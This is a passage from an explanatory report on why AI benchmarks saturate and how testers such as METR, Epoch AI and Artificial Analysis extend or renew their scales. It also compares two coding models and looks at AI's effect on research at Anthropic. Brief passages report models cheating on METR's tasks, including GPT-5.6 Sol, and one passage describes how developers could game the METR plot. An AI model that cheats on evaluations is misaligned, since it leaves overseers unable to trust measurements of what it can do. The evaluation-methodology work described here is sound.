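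Testers can avoid some of the waste by keeping harder tasks in reserve until the easier ones stop distinguishing the top models. In October 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis replaced the physics benchmark CritPt in its index with a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems in a new version, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Using fewer problems makes the score less precise, although running each one five times helps a little.

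It is hard to predict how long a reserve will last. Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs of various models on FrontierMath and estimated that the models together would probably solve less than 70% of the problems, however many times they tried. That estimate applied only to the models of the time, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

### Scores without a maximum

A percentage can't rise above 100, but some other scores, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, have no fixed limit. Judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the winner's rating rises relative to the loser's. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra is about 90 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a set of long business projects. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 63% of comparisons. But a rating doesn't show whether either model's work is good enough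 to use, and it depends on the judges. Artificial Analysis uses AI models as judges and replaced some of them in September 2026.

In July, METR (2026) proposed a different kind of open-ended score, the expenditure horizon, for optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable quantity such as a program's running time. The horizon is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets, because they find the easy gains quickly, and worse on large ones, because they run out of ideas. A better agent stays ahead up to a larger budget, so its horizon is longer.

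METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight GPUs. Competitors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR first estimated how much human labour these gains took. Two leading contributors said that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other contributions and settled on 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

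METR then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and METR reran the apparent improvements to rule out luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, meaning that $3,300 would buy a speed-up of about 1.3% from either the model or a human. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300.

The weakest part of the method is the estimate of human cost, and the results are very sensitive to it:

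| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest cost, both horizons shrink by more than 90% and the models' ranking reverses. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low because it leaves out earlier published research and time spent thinking about ideas. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking.

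The agents' side of the comparison is uncertain too. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its harness encouraged wasteful experiments. But only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes the project's maintainer would accept, and some of the rest worked only for this exact target. METR also doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on the speedrun.

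The score has no maximum, but it would stop working if agents became better value than people at every budget, because the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon to report. METR suggests that testers could then report what each further 1% of improvement costs with an agent. The method also needs a problem on which people have made steady progress at a known cost, and few problems have such a record. In an earlier note, METR (2026) recommended public competitions partly because a long history of contributions gives a rough idea of how much effort they took.

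### Problems nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems has no answers to leak, at least at first. The 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős come from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Many Erdős problems have stayed open only because hardly anyone tried them, so Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues them, picked ones he considered difficult and important. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

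Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the others solved none.

Astra scored 97.6% on one mathematics test and 3% on another, and neither score is much use for comparing it with a close competitor. The other four models all scored zero on the second test. Astra's lead there is weak evidence by itself, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, the same model would solve both about half the time.

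Epoch AI's further attempts show that Astra's successes were not luck. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and more attempts, it also solved three others. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI rightly leaves the extra solutions out of the score because the other models didn't get the same chance.

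Lean makes proofs easy to check, but it also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's conjectures, its written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version later took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could therefore solve a problem on the list and still run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

The problems also get solved over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then could have seen these solutions in training. Once testers have to leave out the solved problems, the remaining ones will tend to be the hardest, so more models will score zero.

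First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, also sets research-level problems but has people check the answers. Nature reported in June 2026 that in the second round, four AI systems tried ten problems that were not in their training data, and anonymous specialists assessed the results. The specialists used grades like an academic journal's, from flawless to rejected, according to The FAS Current. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven problems basically right.

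This left room for improvement without giving every system a score of zero. But the test needs specialists for each problem, and with only ten problems the margin of error is about 30 percentage points. Checking can also fail without careful organisation. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some solutions in the first round were nearly impossible to verify, and it was sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had helped the AI. For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves.

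### Renewing the tasks

Testers can also keep answers out of training data by basing tasks on material that is newer than the models. The AIME mathematics competition, for example, has new problems every year. Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 problems in its index with the 2025 ones in August 2025. The following January it dropped AIME altogether in an overhaul that, according to VentureBeat, addressed tests on which the leading models no longer differed much. New problems of the same difficulty protect against memorised answers, but they don't help distinguish between models that have mastered that level.

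Some benchmarks get harder as testers update them. For Dynabench, people write questions that a current model gets wrong. This biases the test against that model, because its failures determine which questions the test includes. To compare models with such questions, testers should collect equal numbers written against each model, or use questions written against a model that isn't in the comparison.

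Renewing a test can be cheap for a company that has its own tasks. The company with the billing system in the earlier example paid $8,000 to turn 100 repairs into automated tests. At that rate, it could replace 25 of them with recent repairs for $2,000 a quarter, which would keep the test current as the company's code changes.

### Linking an old version to a new one

When testers replace tasks, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless something connects the two versions of the test. The simplest connection is a group of tasks that appear in both. In an invented example, the versions share 50 tasks. Model A's developer withdrew it before the new version came out, and model B has taken only the new version.

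| | Whole old version | Shared tasks | Whole new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | – |
| B | – | 80% | 55% |

The overall scores make A look better, but on the shared tasks B is 20 points ahead, so the new version must be harder. The logistic scale behind Epoch AI's index gives an estimate of how A would have done on it:

- On the shared tasks, A is at ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and B at ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so B leads by 0.98.
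- B's score on the new version corresponds to ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.
- A would be 0.98 lower, at −0.78, which corresponds to a score of about 31%.

By the same reasoning, B would have scored about 86% on the old version. These figures are rough, because with 50 shared tasks the margin of error on B's lead is about 12 points.

The estimate will also be wrong if the shared tasks have leaked. If B memorised some of the answers, its measured lead will be too large and A's estimated score too low. Testers should keep the shared tasks secret and make sure they cover the same mix of work as each full version. The harness and the grader also have to stay the same. If some older models are still available, running them on both versions provides a second estimate.

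Changes to the Artificial Analysis index show how misleading scores can be without such a link. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index at its launch in early September 2026, and 53 within a week. The model hadn't changed, but the index had gone from version 4.1.1 to version 4.3.

Artificial Analysis (2026) says it removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and added harder tests. One was GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit only for answers that meet every criterion. Astra's answers did so about a third of the time. A test with 10% of the weight adds almost ten points to a model's index score if the model scores near 100% on the test, but only about three if it scores 33%.

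The models' scores didn't all fall by the same amount, so subtracting eight points from every old score wouldn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis gives it 51 on version 4.3. If Astra's 61 came from version 4.1.1, which was current when Astra launched, Opus 5 went from two points ahead of Astra to two points behind. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also grew, from four points on version 4.2 to six on version 4.3, which came out only days later.

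Artificial Analysis publishes a list of changes and scores current models on each new version, so readers can compare the models in any one table. Comparing scores from different versions can mislead. The top models had reached 73 on the index before its overhaul in January 2026, so a chart that put Astra's 53 next to that figure would make it look as if AI had got much worse. The company says it had held back updates to keep the index stable, until progress became too fast to wait. Publishing the leading models' scores on both versions for a few months would make such changes easier to follow.

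### Hard tasks and ordinary work

The tests that last longest are often the least like the work most people do. Few buyers need a proof of an open conjecture, and a model that is good at mathematics may not be the best at other work. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, according to Epoch's *AI in math*.

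Artificial Analysis found an even sharper contrast between two tests. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 19 percentage points on the difficult computer tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, but trailed it by about 45 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its index the next month, although someone choosing a model for office work would have had good reason to look at its results.

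A test can last even if its tasks are ordinary. AutomationBench-AA has 657 business workflows in areas such as sales and customer support. Astra scored 68.5% when it got credit for each objective it completed, but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule. Requiring the whole job to be right leaves more room for improvement, and it is closer to what an employer needs if any mistake means someone has to redo the work. However, a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

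Tests of ordinary work may still saturate. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this can be good news, because saturating a valid test means the models have mastered the task. A buyer whose work closely resembles the tasks can then choose between the leading models on price and speed. Forecasters and safety evaluators still need harder tests, because they have to know what the strongest models can do beyond ordinary work.

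## Extending METR's time-horizon scale as models outgrow it

When Artificial Analysis changes the tasks in its index, old scores stop being comparable with new ones. METR's time horizon should have less of this problem because its unit, the working time of skilled people, doesn't depend on any particular test. In principle, METR can keep adding longer tasks without changing the unit. But its estimates have shifted when it changed the tasks or the statistics, and by early 2026 the best models could solve most of its tasks.

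### From human times to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some came from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and METR wrote 66 shorter ones.

To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean therefore gives one slow worker less influence. An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

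METR assumes that the chance of success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of the human time rises:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling of that time, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A computer finds the values of β and *h* that best fit the agent's results.

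Suppose, with invented results, that a model attempts 20 tasks at each of four lengths:

| Time people need | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved out of 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 3 |

The best fit has a time horizon of about 2.5 hours and a β of 0.65. This curve predicts success rates of 90%, 71%, 40% and 15%, which are very close to the actual results. It falls to 80% at 35 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon.

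A horizon of 2.5 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every 2.5-hour task. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

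In the 2025 paper, the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of 56 minutes.

### Why the estimate becomes unstable at the top

The model in the example usually solves the shorter tasks and fails the longer ones, so it has plenty of results on both sides of the 50% point. One more success on a 16-hour task would only raise its time horizon from 2.5 to 2.8 hours.

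Now take a stronger model that solves all the tasks of 15 minutes and one hour, and 19 of the 20 four-hour tasks. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how many 16-hour tasks it solves:

| 16-hour tasks solved out of 20 | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 hours | 13 hours |
| 16 | 42 hours | 16 hours |
| 17 | 63 hours | 20 hours |
| 18 | 124 hours | 32 hours |
| 19 | about 560 hours | 89 hours |

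A model with a true success rate of 85% on these tasks could easily get any of the results in the table by chance. Because it solves more than half of even the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% beyond the length of the longest task. The 50% time horizon is then an extrapolation that depends on the slope of the curve, which in turn depends on a handful of failures. The 80% horizon is more stable, at least until the model solves more than 80% of the longest tasks.

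Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical artefact.

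### Time Horizon 1.1 and the March correction

At the start of January 2026, the podcast page for AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gave the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 50 minutes. By the end of the month, METR had raised the figure for the same model to 5 hours 20 minutes, using a newly released version of the scale, Time Horizon 1.1.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times.

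METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It published figures under both versions for these, among others:

| Model | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
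| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The seven models are in the same order in both versions, but the ratios between their time horizons changed a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon went from about seven times that of the later GPT-4 in the original version to 17 times in the new one, while Opus 4.5's went from just over twice GPT-5's to one and a half times.

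Progress looked faster because the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better set of tasks. That is a reasonable choice, but time horizons from the two versions aren't quite comparable.

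METR had also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the original tasks with both frameworks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. But on the new tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, and the differences for two other models were just as small. METR attributes most of the change in the scale to the change of tasks and to chance.

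In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, and the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The figures in the January table are therefore somewhat too high for the strongest models. Regularization is a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, such as a very steep curve. A penalty that is too strong makes the curve too flat, which changes the estimate most for models whose curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks. In the example, the stronger model has a time horizon of 63 hours when it solves 17 of the 16-hour tasks. If its curve were 10% flatter but still passed through the same point at 16 hours, its time horizon would be 73 hours. An error of this kind would explain why the correction mainly affected recent models.

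### Running out of long tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A month later, METR had no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

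Adding longer tasks would extend the scale, but timing people on them is expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That is at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of the tasks themselves. Some people would also fail or give up, and their attempts wouldn't count towards METR's average, which uses only successful ones.

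METR had already come to rely on estimates for the lengths of most of its longest tasks, for instance from experts who judge how long the work would take. The original version had human times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and Time Horizon 1.1 had them for only five of 31. So the part of the scale that matters most for the current leading models rests mainly on judgment, although the scale's appeal is that it is based on how long people actually took.

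### The November 2026 update

METR extended the scale again on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

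GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. It gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but other evidence makes them plausible. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, mentions a chart for which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam doubts that such figures apply to real work, but the chart suggests that the new tasks haven't moved the scale far from the old one's trend.

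METR also tested work that needs judgment. A program can't score this work, so it doesn't fit easily on the time scale. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a comparison with people. A METR researcher may reject most of her colleagues' ideas for evaluations too, so the result on evaluation ideas would be more informative if we knew what share of human proposals pass. Still, a model that can do a week of well-specified programming but can't propose one useful evaluation is weaker at research than its time horizon suggests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, was not surprised by the results. He welcomed the more creative tests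 and thinks researchers need to do much more of this work.

### Errors in the human times

If METR has to estimate how long tasks take people, it matters how large the errors are likely to be and whether they grow with task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to examine these errors. METR treats each human time as exactly known, even if it comes from one or two people or from a guess. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals for the time horizons by 14%.

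Systematic errors have a much bigger effect. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could actually be 17 hours or 92. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, because the people who finish a hard task tend to be faster, so using only their times underestimates how long the task takes.

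METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because professionals who already know a project finish sooner than METR's contractors do. Both biases are probably real, and nobody knows which is larger. That uncertainty matters to a company that wants to know whether a model can do a job that takes its own staff a day.

The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is because an error that multiplies all the times by the same number scales every model's time horizon by the same factor, which doesn't change the growth rate.

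But an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks, which really take eight hours. A model family that seems to go from one hour to 16 has then doubled its time horizon three times, not four. If METR's chart shows a doubling every four months, the true figure is about 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler worries about the opposite error. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make long tasks look too short and progress too slow. The reanalysis couldn't test this because METR has not released the necessary data. Those data would be worth having, since METR relies more on estimated times with every extension.

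Human time also may not always be a good measure of how difficult a task is for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models to estimate how difficulty varies with human time, without assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty for models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. Outside that range, METR's assumption held up fairly well.

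So going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and most of that rise was in the easier range. The next rise, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, took only 14 months even though it was in the harder range. If Fithian is right, the chart overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024 relative to what followed, so the finding doesn't support critics who think the recent acceleration is an illusion.

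Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. The paper recommends reading time horizons alongside plots showing how well human completion time tracks difficulty, especially as testers add longer tasks. METR's November update has an appendix of such diagnostics.

### Tidy tasks, public topics and the 50% bar

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself listed in the 2025 paper. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and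 biased sample of METR's peers.

METR accepts most of the first point. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The contractors in its sample have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical programmers. But if they are faster than typical programmers, the chart understates how long the tasks would take most people.

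METR's main defence is that the growth trend generalises across domains better than specific time horizons do. In other domains, it found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This is a good answer to the claim that progress is confined to software, but it also means that "a 16-hour time horizon" is meaningless unless the kind of task is specified. Witkin goes too far, however, because the scale is informative about well-specified software work and agrees fairly closely with indices built from many other benchmarks.

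Developers could also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the makers of HCAST have published a description of each of its tasks, and that METR used only 14 tasks in a range that mattered a lot at the time. Most of those 14 are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, so a developer could buy or generate similar training material. METR keeps its own tasks private, which prevents models from memorising the answers but doesn't prevent developers from training them on the same topics. A model trained this way would get better at those kinds of task, but its time horizon would exaggerate its ability at other software work. The larger version makes this harder to do, and open-ended tasks probably make it harder still.

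The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to METR's 50% success threshold because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. He considers unreliability the central weakness of current AI. He also denies that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, because the same tasks left plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% or 95% success.

Using an 80% success threshold instead of 50% delays the point at which models outgrow METR's scale, but not by much. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was about four hours, well within the range METR could measure. But if its 50% horizon was 16 hours, the 80% horizon was only two doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach the same limit in about seven months.

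METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it hard to measure how long people take to do them. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar. This is only a reasonable guess, so a company that needs 99% reliability should test for it on its own work.

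### What stayed comparable

The order of models has been the most stable result. All seven models in the table above stayed in the same order when METR replaced or changed a large share of its tasks, although most were far enough apart that a different order would have been surprising.

The long-run doubling time, measured since 2019, also stayed at 196 days after the move to Time Horizon 1.1. METR did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so it joined their old values to the new ones for later models. The old and joined series agree partly because they share their earliest points, which strongly influence the slope.

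But the long-run rate turned out to be a poor guide to 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee explains that it implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. The faster recent rates did better, even across the change of tasks in November. If you start from the 320 minutes of Opus 4.5 and extend the trends from January by the nine months or so until GPT-6 Astra came out, you get these predictions:

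| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Predicted time horizon for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | about 14 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | about 24 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | about 48 hours |

On METR's new tasks, Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, or one work week, which is between the two faster predictions. This is some evidence that the old and new versions measure much the same thing, but it isn't strong, because the starting value for Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from three to 12 hours.

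The hours and the ratios between models did not stay comparable across versions of the scale, and small differences in the growth rate change forecasts a lot. If the time horizon is one work week (40 hours) today, in a year it would be about 400 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, but about 130 hours with a doubling time of seven months. Forecasters should therefore use values from a single version, say which one, and check whether their conclusions hold at other plausible growth rates.

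Someone choosing between two models should make a paired comparison of their results on each task, which METR's published data allows, rather than subtract one time horizon from the other. The horizons' intervals can overlap heavily, as they do in Time Horizon 1.1 for GPT-5 (117 to 480 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes). A paired comparison also doesn't use the human completion times, so errors in those times don't affect it.

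## Reaching a verdict when evaluations disagree

A paired comparison needs both models' results on every task, but readers of published scores rarely have more than totals. These come from several organisations, which used different harnesses, chose different tests and in some cases sell one of the models. Two cases from autumn 2026 show how much readers can conclude from such evidence. One is a choice between two coding models, and the other is how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

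### GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 for coding

OpenAI launched Astra in early September 2026, calling it "the best model for software engineering to date". Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presented Opus 5.5 as "the new leading model". Suppose a software team wants to know which model writes better code.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports the scores Anthropic published for both models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives independent measurements of Astra. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*, a French comparison, compiles results from several testers, and EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) covers a test from December. A dash in the table marks a missing score.

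| Test | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Who ran or reported it | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (complex command-line tasks) | 57.9% | 66.4% | Reported by Anthropic | Partly, since Anthropic sells one of the models |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.6% | 59.6% | Run by Artificial Analysis | Yes |
| FrontierCode (code that is ready to merge) | 53.3% | 54.4% | Reported by Journal du Net | Probably |
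| DeepSWE (complex code) | 74.1% | – | Reported by Journal du Net | No |
| Coding Agent Index, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex | 62 | – | Run by Artificial Analysis | No |
| Improving 100 scientific programs | – | Beat the expert solution on 86 | Reported by EconoTimes | No |

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 8.5 points on Terminal-Bench, while Artificial Analysis reports no lead. Most of the difference comes from Opus 5.5, whose scores differ by 6.8 points between the two sources, which nearly agree about Astra. Anthropic also reports a higher score than Artificial Analysis for its older model Fable 5.1 (55.8% against 52%). A likely explanation is that Anthropic knows which settings suit its own models.

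The safeguards on Opus 5.5 could also affect its results. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, which would lower the score in tests of the public version that include such tasks. Chance may also contribute to the difference between the models' scores. If Terminal-Bench 4.0 has about 100 tasks and each model attempted them once, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points.

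FrontierCode measures something closer to what the team wants to know, because companies don't always accept code that works. The models' scores on it differ by 1.1 points, which Journal du Net considers statistically insignificant.

The same article concludes that Astra does better on complex code, but its table has no DeepSWE score for Opus 5.5, so the table can't show that Astra is better on that test. Even if Anthropic published a score, the team would have to know which of Astra's scores to compare it with, because Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 68% on DeepSWE in Codex, six points below the figure in the table. The December test gave agents up to 12 hours to improve working programs, but it doesn't settle the comparison either, because the OpenAI model that EconoTimes names is GPT-6.1 Sol, not Astra.

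Customers' accounts are closer to real work than any of these tests, but they compare each model with its predecessor. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) gives an example in which Opus 5.5 audited and repaired a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, where Opus 5 had needed more than 20. Deloitte found that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting caught 72% of known bugs, compared with 56% for Opus 5 at high effort. These results are good reasons to upgrade from Opus 5, but they are little help in comparing Opus 5.5 with Astra, and Anthropic chose which testers to quote.

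The price difference between Opus 5.5 and Astra is smaller per task than per token. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 60% less than Astra. But Astra uses few tokens. On the Coding Agent Index, it cost $7.09 per task, about 30% less than Opus 5, which therefore cost roughly $10. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. If that is right and holds for coding tasks, Opus 5.5 would cost about $6 per task, about 14% less than Astra.

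The table supports the view that the two models are close in general coding ability, with Opus 5.5 slightly more likely to be better and probably a little cheaper. The team can be fairly confident that neither is far ahead, since the independent run and FrontierCode both show near-ties, but it can have little confidence about which is better. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic itself says that small differences in benchmark scores no longer reliably reflect differences in real use.

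The verdict changes for scientific work on the command line, where Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. Anthropic acknowledged Astra's lead in its own launch material, which makes the result more credible. The whole comparison will also date quickly, since *GPT-6.2 Astra & Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) already covers GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2.

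### AI research at Anthropic, seen from outside

In September 2026, METR evaluated Opus 5.5 to address two harder questions: whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was being developed. Over ten business days, METR gave the model five tasks through Anthropic's API, the interface that customers' software uses.

The tasks included the constrained NanoGPT Speedrun and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests reasoning using a set of rated arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

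Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concluded that no dramatic acceleration had occurred and that the model was "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and it described the external testing as consistent with this. That leaves room for a smaller effect, and the newsletter thezvi cites an estimate from the same document of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up.

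Tests of this kind are much better evidence about a model than about a company, because a model that can't finish a long research project alone may still save every researcher hours a day. They are even weaker evidence about the past, since a test of a finished model can't show how fast people worked while building it.

### The same question from inside

METR was already collecting better evidence. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing around 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR's staff published their assessment on 5 November.

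The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025. The answer depends on which models and methods go into the calculation:

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, in the system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's index, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
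| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
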